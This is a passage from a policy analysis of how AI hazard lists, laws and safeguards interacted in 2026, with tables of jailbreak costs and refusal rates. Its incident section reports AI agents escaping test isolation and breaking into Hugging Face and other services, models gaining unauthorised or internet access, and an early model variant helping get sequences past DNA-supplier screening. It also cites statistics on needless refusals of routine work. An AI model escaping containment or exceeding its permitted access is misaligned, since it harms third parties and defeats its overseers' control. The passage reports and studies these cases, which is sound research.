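| OpenAI, voluntary (April 2025) | Yes | Research only | Yes | Research only | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, legal (May 2026) | Yes | Yes, without its own risk levels | Yes | Yes | Under loss of control | Yes, "exploratory" |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
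| Meta (2025) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| xAI (2025) | Yes | Within weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | No | No |

All five companies cover chemical and biological weapons, which Order 14409 omits. If competing companies find biology tests good enough to act on, flaws in those tests are probably not why the order leaves out biology.

Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattack, even though the company kept Mythos, the model whose hacking ability alarmed Washington, from the public in April 2026. A company may therefore act on a hazard that its policy doesn't list. The policy's weapons thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons, whereas the 2025 version that Stelling and colleagues graded also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

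Anthropic's thresholds for AI itself go well beyond the American order. One applies to systems with enough access and skill to plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained. Another applies when Anthropic's models could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or when the company observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress for reasons that plausibly include automation. Both thresholds would apply to a model Anthropic never released. OpenAI's voluntary framework likewise covers major agents that only its own staff use.

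### Whether law changes the lists

The timing is mixed evidence on whether law determines which hazards companies track. If it did, their lists should have moved towards the EU code and SB 53 as these took shape.

| Date | Event | Reason the developer gave |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Third draft of the EU code keeps manipulation compulsory | – |
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion and moves nuclear weapons to research | The five tests |
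| July 2025 | Final EU code | – |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds manipulation | Its own research |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | – |
| December 2025 | Anthropic publishes a legal framework | SB 53 and other legal requirements |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its voluntary policy | Competitors might not take the same precautions |
| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes a legal framework | SB 53 and the EU code |
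| August 2026 | OpenAI announces changes to its voluntary framework | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability |

OpenAI dropped persuasion just after European drafters confirmed that they wanted companies to assess it, so the draft code evidently didn't deter the company. DeepMind made its addition two months after the final code, which Google signed, and the code may have encouraged the change. But DeepMind cited its research as the reason, and it would have needed some months to develop a threshold.

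Developers attribute only their separate legal frameworks to law. Anthropic published the first from a major developer on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, all CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) announced its own on 28 May and said it explains how the company's practices "align with emerging legal requirements".

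OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced that day, returned manipulation to one of the company's lists after 13 months. The framework's wording shows that the list came from the EU code and California law. Its definition of loss of control combines the EU code's wording with California's list of crimes, and its definition of severe harm includes California's thresholds for deaths and property losses. A cyberattack that cost $20 billion and killed nobody would meet this framework's threshold for severe harm but fall far below the voluntary framework's.

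For manipulation and nuclear weapons, the law seems to have changed OpenAI's list of hazards sooner than its tests. OpenAI's legal framework sets three risk levels each for hacking, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The framework names nuclear weapons as a risk but repeats the explanation from 2025 that they can't be fully studied without classified information. Its two higher CBRN levels describe only biological and chemical threats.

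Having two frameworks also keeps the law from applying to the voluntary list. Anthropic writes that it wants its voluntary policy to stay focused on the risks it prioritises most, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". SB 53 requires a large developer to justify any material change to the framework it publishes under that law, and the state can fine the developer for breaking its own commitments. If a hazard appears only in a voluntary policy, the company can probably drop it without having to justify the change or risk a fine. A company could also reasonably want to try new commitments without risking a fine whenever one proves unworkable.

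Events seem to change voluntary frameworks more directly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's planned changes to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence about Astra, and doesn't mention a legal requirement. Constantin notes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that most of the existing framework dates from December 2023. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. On 28 September 2026, four weeks after Astra officially reached that level, the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

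The planned changes mainly affect when OpenAI applies its safeguards, particularly during training, rather than which hazards it lists. An alarming event can therefore lead a company to widen its coverage without adding new hazard domains.

### Laws that copied companies

The lists may match because regulators borrowed from companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea of such policies to a 2023 proposal by METR and dates the first company policy to September of that year, a month before Order 14110 and well before the EU code or SB 53. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

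Anthropic made much the same argument when it published its legal framework, writing that SB 53 formalised practices that "responsible labs already voluntarily follow" and would stop companies from quietly abandoning them. Anthropic had supported the law, so it had an interest in presenting the law as modest and achievable. But the dates support its claim that labs already followed these practices for weapons, hacking and autonomy.

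OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. These correspond almost exactly to the four risks that the EU code made compulsory in July 2025, three months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. Manipulation then returned in OpenAI's legal framework, so European law in effect restored part of the company's original list.

Similar hazard lists in company frameworks and regulations don't prove that one copied the other, since companies and officials consulted many of the same researchers. Executive Order 14110 also listed weapons, hacking and evasion of control two months before OpenAI published its framework. Regulators added hazards of their own, too. The European drafters began with discrimination, which the leading companies' frameworks did not track, and OpenAI's framework took its clause on crimes by unsupervised models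 from California's law. Borrowing probably explains the similarities among the core hazards better than it explains the differences among the less central ones.

Company frameworks and laws now influence each other. In November 2025, METR (2025) published a template for company frameworks that draws mainly on the EU code, and secondarily on SB 53 and METR's own survey of existing policies. A developer that used it would adopt legal wording that partly comes from earlier company policies. Companies also propose new lists of hazards to lawmakers. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) suggested federal duties for four categories of risk, including biological weapons, offensive hacking and loss of control. The proposal would require developers to test for these hazards and answer to an agency with power to act on the results, which neither SB 53 nor Order 14409 requires.

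## Whether developers protect covered hazards better

A developer can list a hazard without making its models any safer against it. Better evidence of protection comes from how developers release their models and how well their safeguards work when outsiders test them. Hacking and biological weapons are the most useful pair to compare, because Order 14409 names hacking but not biological weapons.

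### Restricted releases in mid-2026

In late June 2026 two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. About 20 companies got access on 26 June, and the restriction lasted about two weeks. Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that by 8 July the White House had cleared a general release for the next day, after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives.

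OpenAI had been somewhat cautious on its own. It had been showing the model to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It did not expect the government to approve each customer, or to start with so few. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI gave its own reasons for a phased release: the model was much more capable than earlier ones, and benchmarks can't capture every way people might use it or combine it with other tools. But it attributed the small preview to the government's request, and wrote that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". The Information reports that Altman gave staff the same explanation and told them complying was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

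Official pressure therefore explains why the group was small and why each customer needed approval, though OpenAI might have released the model in stages anyway. The request probably had little effect on the model's safeguards. OpenAI had already spent weeks testing them and had used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on an automated search for weaknesses, though some of this work may have followed the order of 2 June or the talks that led to it. The safeguards also included filters for hacking and biology, so OpenAI was strengthening protection against a hazard that the order omits.

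Companies were also restricting access to hacking ability before the order. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners in April. According to Neowin, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, only to people defending critical infrastructure, although it had opened an older cyber model to thousands of developers a month earlier. Fortune (2026) contrasts OpenAI's June restriction, which the company described as voluntary, with the export-control order that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

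The official restrictions may have added little safety. CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* found that the private reports behind the action against Anthropic described abilities that older, open-source and Chinese models already had. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, says such limits don't gain "five to ten years" and isn't sure they justify the burden on defenders. Restricting a release only delays access, and once a model is public, protection depends on its safeguards.

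### What outside testers found

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, in June and July 2026. They used 1,500 jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer a request it should refuse, and 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five hazards. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests for one hazard. The table gives their estimates of what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. "Over $14,200" means that they found none and are 95% confident that finding one, if it exists, would cost at least that much.

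| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

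For hacking, the strongest models would cost an attacker at least 69 times as much as the weakest. Within Grok or Gemini, the costs for hazards other than biology vary only by a factor of about two.

Biology is different, because none of the four models had a universal jailbreak for it. If the order were driving safeguards, hacking should be the best-protected hazard. State laws and the EU code don't explain biology's stronger protection either, because they name chemical weapons alongside biological ones, and chemical weapons were the easiest hazard to unlock in both Grok and Gemini.

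Biology's lead may come partly from how the answers were graded. Timm and colleagues used a program to classify each answer as harmful or not. Compared with human judgments, it missed 33% of the harmful biology answers but only 11% of the harmful hacking answers. If it missed answers evenly, a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score 67% and fail the 75% test. But the misses can't have been that even, because the program missed 27% of the harmful explosives answers and the study still found universal jailbreaks for explosives.

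Hacking's rank among the hazards depends on how one calculates the cost of a jailbreak. In the table, it is the most expensive of the four hazards for which Grok and Gemini failed. But FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for Grok at $24 and calls hacking the model's weakest area. The lower figure apparently comes from dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found, without allowing for near-duplicates. The models rank in the same order either way, so the results are better evidence of how developers compare than of which hazards they protect best.

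Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures something different, the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, has scored 54 models for chemical misuse and 54 for biological misuse. These are its results for three models released in November 2026, where lower is better:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
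| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

All three models did slightly worse on biology than on chemistry, the reverse of FAR.AI's result for Grok and Gemini. Google's model was 2.9 to 4.3 percentage points worse than OpenAI's models, while each model's scores for the two hazards differed by at most 1.5 points. Even with a 1.4% chance per attempt, a persistent attacker would have about even odds of at least one success in 50 attempts if the attempts were independent, though the developer might notice and block the account first. The tracker's four catastrophic risk areas don't include hacking misuse, so it can't show whether developers protect better against that hazard.

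A model can also pass one test of biological safeguards and do poorly on another. FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. But SecureBio, an independent evaluator, reported in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk biology questions in a test after the model's limited release. The best models refuse more than 90%. Both results can be true because a model that answers a third of dangerous questions falls well short of the 75% that FAR.AI requires for a universal jailbreak.

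### Differences between developers and between hazards

The broadest comparison is by Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They tested 18 models from nine developers on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, which they sorted into the EU code's four hazards. Scores run from 0 (least safe) to 100 (safest). The figures below count only a model's worst response to each item.

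| Developer | CBRN | Cyber | Loss of control | Manipulation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 85.7 | 73.3 | 75.4 | 59.8 | 73.5 |
| OpenAI | 82.4 | 67.9 | 64.4 | 55.4 | 67.5 |
| xAI | 65.4 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 | 59.6 |
| Z.ai | 62.8 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 48.1 | 59.3 |
| Google | 60.9 | 52.3 | 52.9 | 37.4 | 50.9 |
| Alibaba | 53.6 | 47.8 | 52.9 | 39.1 | 48.3 |
| Meta | 37.5 | 34.3 | 32.5 | 31.3 | 33.9 |
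| DeepSeek | 29.2 | 23.5 | 38.8 | 35.0 | 31.6 |
| Mistral | 9.4 | 10.2 | 25.2 | 26.7 | 17.9 |

Scores vary more between developers than between hazards. The nine developers' overall scores span 55.6 points, while the average scores for the four hazards span only 12.5, from 41.6 for manipulation to 54.1 for CBRN. Nine scores will usually span a wider range than four, but the standard deviation, which largely corrects for the number of scores, is also more than three times as large for developers (about 18 points against 5.5).

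Comparing developers is more reliable than comparing hazards, because every developer's models faced the same items, while each hazard has its own. The manipulation items may be harder to pass, and they were harder to write. When a reviewer checked a sample of the reworded items, only 67% of those on manipulation still tested the original harm, compared with 92% for cyber. The developers' scores also depend on which models were tested. Anthropic's scores come from Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, while half of Meta's come from a small, older Llama model.

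The six highest-ranked developers score lowest on manipulation, which is also the hazard that the fewest laws and company frameworks cover. This is consistent with the idea that coverage improves protection, but harder test items would produce the same pattern. The EU code names all four hazards, yet developers' scores still differ widely. Some of the small models probably fall below the AI Act's threshold, but the gap is also wide among larger models, with Claude Sonnet 5 scoring 73 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scoring 31. The shared list of hazards had not led to similar levels of protection by September 2026, although the Commission had only gained the power to fine providers a month earlier.

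### Private testing of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI protects its models against biological misuse by training them to refuse dangerous requests and by running separate filters that block requests or answers. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it gave SecureBio access to several variants, including one with the biological filters off, so that the testers could see what the model would refuse by itself. SecureBio published the results in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

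In one task, a model is asked to help get genetic sequences past the checks that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With the filters off, the early variant refused 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models tested the same way had refused all of them. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before helping. This reduced the immediate risk, but SecureBio warned that the advice could still apply to dangerous sequences.

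SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported the problem on 30 October. Before it delivered its final report on 13 November, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even with the filters off. Variants with the full public safeguards had always refused every request, so ordinary users probably wouldn't have got this help even without the fix. The fix matters if someone gets around the filters, or if OpenAI turns them off for a trusted customer.

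This is good evidence that a private tester can get a safeguard improved within weeks for a hazard the order doesn't name. It is weaker evidence about how much safer the model became, because the same task revealed the weakness and confirmed the repair. The new variant might still give similar help in situations the task doesn't cover. SecureBio also depends on developers for access and can't make them fix anything. It sometimes asks companies to pay its costs, though its published rules forbid funding that depends on the results.

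OpenAI's voluntary framework also tracks biology, and California law requires large developers to assess it. The case therefore shows that OpenAI didn't need the federal order to act, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would have acted if nothing had covered biology. The testing wasn't new, since SecureBio had examined GPT-5.5 in the first half of April 2026, before the model's release.

### A before-and-after comparison

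To estimate the order's effect, one could measure how much safeguards against hacking improved after June 2026 and subtract the improvement in biological safeguards over the same period:

Effect = (hacking after − hacking before) − (biology after − biology before)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that improved protection against both hazards equally, such as a better general filter. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if protection against both hazards would have improved by the same amount without the order.

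Published figures allow only a rough comparison, for one developer. Timm and colleagues also tested Grok 4.3, the model before Grok 4.5. Of the 500 jailbreaks an expert chose, 10 were universal for biology in Grok 4.3 and none were in Grok 4.5. For hacking, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Protection therefore improved for biology, which Trump's order omits, but not for hacking, which it names. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the order. But FAR.AI tested even Grok 4.3 after Trump signed the order, in the week of 29 June, and xAI had only weeks to respond before Grok 4.5 came out.

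The same calculation for Anthropic and OpenAI gives zero, because neither their older models nor their newer ones had any universal jailbreaks. Their safeguards may still have improved, since a test can't measure further improvement in a model that already passes it.

SecureBio has before-and-after results only for biology. Its BioTIER test has 542 questions written by experts. Models should refuse 398 of them when they come from the general public and answer the other 144. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that over three months, refusals of the dangerous questions rose by almost 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell for GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, and barely changed for Claude Opus 4.8. Biology is therefore an unsteady baseline for comparison with other hazards, and a comparison based on a single company could show either result by chance.

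The following refusal rates are invented, to show how the calculation would work with suitable data:

| Hazard | Before June 2026 | After June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, named in the order | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| Biology, not named | 75% | 87% | +12 points |

The estimated effect is 20 − 12 = 8 percentage points. If each rate came from a separate set of 200 requests, the margin of error would be about 12 points, so the order might have had no effect. With FAR.AI's 72 requests per hazard, the margin would be about 19 points. Testing the same requests before and after, or testing many developers, would usually narrow the margin.

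A real estimate would require several things that nobody has published together:

- results from the same hacking and biology tests, on models from several developers, beginning before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026
- the dates on which developers changed their safeguards, because BioTIER scores can shift from one day to the next
- a list of the models that the NSA has designated under the order
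- measurements of each model's hacking and biological abilities at the same dates

Researchers would also have to agree on what makes a safeguard effective. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says there is no agreed way to judge how effective biology safeguards are or to compare models.

Even with these data, the estimate could be too low because OpenAI's real-time filters cover both hacking and biology. If the order led the company to improve the whole system, protection against biology risks would improve too, and subtracting that improvement would hide part of the order's effect. Open-weight models, which the August framework reportedly exempts, could serve as a second comparison group. But their developers can't rely on filters once people run the models themselves, so their safeguards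 might have developed differently anyway.

### Other reasons for stronger safeguards

Models' growing abilities could make the order look more effective than it was. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown software flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. SecureBio found no comparable jump in biology when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Such results would give a developer good reason to strengthen its hacking safeguards more than its biological ones, even without the order. OpenAI's own framework required stronger safeguards once the company decided that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking.

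The companies' own view of the risk also matters, because the best safeguards are older than the order. Timm and colleagues trace them to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Neither Order 14110 nor Order 14409 was in force at either launch, but European drafters were already finishing their code and may have had some influence.

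Fear of lawsuits could strengthen safeguards against many hazards. Timm and colleagues cite a Florida suit that accuses OpenAI of letting ChatGPT help mass shooters, a harm that has little to do with the order's hacking threshold. Reputation probably has a narrower effect, since a developer gains most from improving whatever outsiders measure and publish. FAR.AI showed its full results to the companies before releasing its ranking, which gave Google and xAI a reason to fix their chemical safeguards as well as their hacking ones.

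Customers often push for looser safeguards. Eran Kinsbruner of the security firm Checkmarx complained to CyberScoop that GPT-5.5 would scan local files but not online code repositories, which makes it hard to use in large organisations. Biologists have similar complaints. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of models and software on 61 routine tasks and 46 tasks that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. A company that loses customers over needless refusals may loosen its safeguards even for a hazard that the law covers, unless it gets better at telling routine requests from hazardous ones.

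AI companies have also asked for a compulsory safeguard against biological weapons, though it would not apply to their own models. On 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed the order, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI and OpenAI, Meta's chief AI officer and many scientists signed an open letter to legislators. The letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), calls for a law requiring DNA suppliers to check orders for dangerous sequences, verify customers and keep records. Makers of DNA synthesis machines would have to screen too.

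The letter is some evidence that the companies took biological weapons seriously without pressure from the order. But supporting the law was easy for them, because DNA suppliers would do most of the work. Executives of several suppliers signed too, and many large suppliers already screen orders voluntarily. The signatories describe the evidence about AI's current contribution to the danger as "genuinely mixed" and argue that screening is worthwhile whatever people think of AI. Screening would also give some protection against models with weak safeguards, since a supplier would check an order whichever model had helped the customer.

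## Incidents and risks that fell outside review

Most of the safeguards that outside testers measure are meant to stop people from misusing a released model. Many of the known AI incidents of 2026 happened at other stages, such as in developers' own tests, in internal research or in a war. The table shows, for eight of these incidents, whether a regime in force at the time would have reviewed the model for that hazard at that stage. It includes reviews by developers as well as governments, because most regimes rely on developers.

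| Incident | Hazard | Stage | Would a regime then in force have reviewed the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face and four other services, July 2026 | Cyberattack; loss of control | Internal hacking test | For hacking, by OpenAI. Order 14409 doesn't reach a model with no planned release |
| Claude models gain unauthorised access in three cases, disclosed in summer 2026 | Cyberattack; loss of control | Hacking tests | For hacking, by Anthropic |
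| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 breaks into another company's service, 2026 | Cyberattack; loss of control | Security test | For hacking, by Meta, whose 2025 framework omits loss of control |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol act against real people and organisations, July 2026 | Cyberattack; loss of control | British government test | Yes, by AISI |
| A long-running OpenAI model takes unwanted actions, reported July 2026 | Loss of control | Limited internal use | By OpenAI, whose tests missed the failures |
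| An OpenAI research model gains limited internet access, September 2026 | Loss of control | Research | Not under Order 14409. OpenAI was still writing its rules for training |
| Attackers use cheap open-weight models, from September 2026 | Cyberattack | After release | Probably not |
| A strike hits a school in Minab, Iran, 2026 | Military targeting | Military use | No, under any civilian regime |

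### Break-ins during tests

OpenAI has confirmed the main facts of the Hugging Face case in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The company says its models were going through internal hacking tests, with safeguards reduced so that staff could see the full extent of the risk. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and, without being told to target Hugging Face, compromised its systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

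Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the models got out through a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's maker) in a server that handled software packages. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the company has since deactivated and encrypted it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services but doesn't name them.

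It is less clear how common such break-ins are. Anthropic found its three cases only after OpenAI's report prompted it to look. Axios reported that by 26 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, but that total doesn't show how many were serious.

In the first four cases in the table, the models caused trouble during testing. Hacking was one of the hazards under review, but neither Order 14409 nor the state laws require an outsider to check that the test environment can contain a model that capable.

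Government testers had the same problem. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) identifies GPT-5.6 Sol as the second model in the British tests, alongside Mythos 5. AISI's remit included both hacking and loss of control, so this is the clearest "yes" in the table, and the review itself gave the models their opportunity.

European regulators had little leverage in July. *OpenAI tightens controls*, an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, notes that the EU gained its powers to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their developers only in August. Even then, inspections were limited to models due for release in the EU, which excluded OpenAI's prototype.

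### Why internal use matters

Developers usually run their strongest models internally before releasing them, so a review tied to release comes late. In the reactions that Rosen and O'Brien collected, O'Brien writes that this internal use often happens long before public release, and wants the NSA to consider models that developers never intend to release.

Suppose a developer gives a new model to its staff on 1 February and plans to share it with outside partners on 1 July. The government's 30-day period under Order 14409 would start on 1 June at the earliest, after four months of internal use. The period would never start if the developer kept the model to itself.

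Internal use can also be riskier than public use, because staff may run a model with reduced safeguards and connect it to the company's own code and research systems.

Pre-deployment tests don't always reveal how a model will fail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on one task for a long time. It failed during limited use inside the company, in ways the company's earlier tests hadn't captured. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions and then restored limited access.

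The case supports reviewing internal use, but a single review before staff got the model would probably have relied on the same tests that missed the problem. OpenAI found the problem by letting people use the model under limits. Continued monitoring would therefore catch more than a single review, and reviewers would not have to decide which of the many versions produced during training counts as a new model.

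The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging during development itself. After the July break-ins, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then restored the work in stages, with long delays to its research.

A research model gained limited internet access in September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company responded by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The access and the pause are established, but how close the model came to doing harm is uncertain. California's law already required OpenAI to send the state regular summaries of its internal-use assessments, but those summaries are very different from a review of a single model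 in training.

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The company now requires a review before a model passes from research to staff use and another before release, which fills the gap only at OpenAI and only for as long as it keeps the rule.

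Britain has no compulsory equivalent. AISI writes that it isn't seeking to mandate requirements for developers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models and of controls on internal deployment and training. The first on the list is a more basic gap, the lack of a definition of the harms and of how much risk is acceptable.

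### Attacks with cheap open-weight models

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers who paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The centre considered these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

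Removing the reported American exemption for open-weight models would probably have changed little, because officials looking for state-of-the-art hacking ability have no reason to pick out a cheap model that helps with familiar attacks. The EU's threshold, which depends on computing power, may miss such models too. Resold access is a separate problem, because the model behind it may be a closed one that a government has already reviewed. It is also unclear how much the models contributed to the attackers' success, compared with the automated tools around them.

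### The strike on Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

AI's role in that strike is disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) covers reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

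Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision.

None of the civilian regimes would have reviewed Claude for this use. NSM-25, still in force in February, assigned testing for CBRN weapons, hacking and autonomy. California's law excludes lawful federal activity. Even if a court found the strike unlawful, the law's definition of catastrophic risk would apply only if the model had acted without meaningful human oversight or escaped control, and neither fits Amodei's account. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only by the military.

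Testing the model before release might not have helped. If the cause was an old record of what the building was used for, the software could have worked as designed and still proposed a school as a target. A useful review would have had to examine the data and the human checks as well as the model. The rate of more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds on average, doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each target, because many people can check targets at once.

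Researchers often leave out military applications as well. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) calls them an important part of AI safety governance but excludes them because its research focuses on non-military uses.

### The critique of the CBRN focus

More than a year before the Minab strike, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argued in *Mind the Gap* that policy debate about dangerous uses of AI had centred on "hypothetical and narrow themes", above all CBRN weapons. They thought this focus obscured military intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR), the uses closest to real deployment and to civilian deaths.

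They argue that a commercial model can connect data collected for advertising to a military target list. Developers train these models on personal information that they scrape from the internet or buy from data brokers, and the same information is useful for working out who someone is, where they live and whom they know.

Khlaaf and colleagues cite as precedents Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that the Israeli military used in Gaza. These systems relied on personal data and made error-prone predictions, and Khlaaf and colleagues link them to a large number of civilian deaths. They were not general-purpose models like Claude, but by 2024 companies were also marketing general-purpose models for military work. One contractor, Primer Technologies, advertised a system that wrote targeting reports from public sources, which often contain mistakes and deliberate misinformation.

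Khlaaf and colleagues think the usual controls would not catch such uses. Almost no model in 2024 passed Order 14110's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the order effectively exempted the models that armed forces were using from reporting. Keeping a model's weights secret would not protect its training data either, because attackers can extract some of it just by questioning the model. Khlaaf and colleagues want developers to remove personal data from training sets, and suggest that armed forces may need to keep their systems separate from commercial models.

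OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the primary goal of any frontier safety framework should be to address the most severe risks. It names hacking, CBRN weapons, loss of control and progress towards AI that improves itself.

If there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses a model to start a pandemic that kills a million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year. That is more than 80 times the number of children killed at Minab, though most years would pass without any deaths. At 0.01%, the expected toll is 100 a year. The reply therefore depends on a probability that nobody has measured, which is partly what Khlaaf and colleagues mean by "hypothetical".

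Events since 2024 have strengthened both sides' arguments. The reported use of Claude in Maven supports the warning about commercial models in military targeting. In 2025, several developers found that they couldn't rule out their models giving novices meaningful help in making biological weapons, which makes that risk harder to dismiss.

The claim that a focus on CBRN weapons crowds out military uses looks weaker, because Order 14409 dropped CBRN weapons altogether and military targeting did not take their place. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* includes the complaint that the August framework, judging by leaks, doesn't seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety. Khlaaf and colleagues leave open whether the neglect of military uses was deliberate. Governments may prefer to oversee their own forces separately, whatever other hazards the reviews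 cover.

### What incident records leave out

Incident records are a poor guide to the risk of rare catastrophes. If the chance of disaster is 1% each year, there is a 97% chance that three years will pass without one. Even if the yearly chance were 63%, there would still be about a 5% chance of three years without a disaster. The absence of an AI-assisted pandemic so far is therefore consistent with anything from negligible to intolerable risk, so reviewers have to rely on tests and arguments instead.

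Incident records also overrepresent incidents that are easy to detect. A hack leaves logs and a victim with reason to complain. A voter whom a chatbot has manipulated may never know it, and investigators of a disease outbreak might not find out that the culprit had used a model. Suppose hacking and manipulation were equally common, but investigators noticed 80% of the hacking incidents and 5% of the manipulation. Hacking would then appear 16 times as common in the records.

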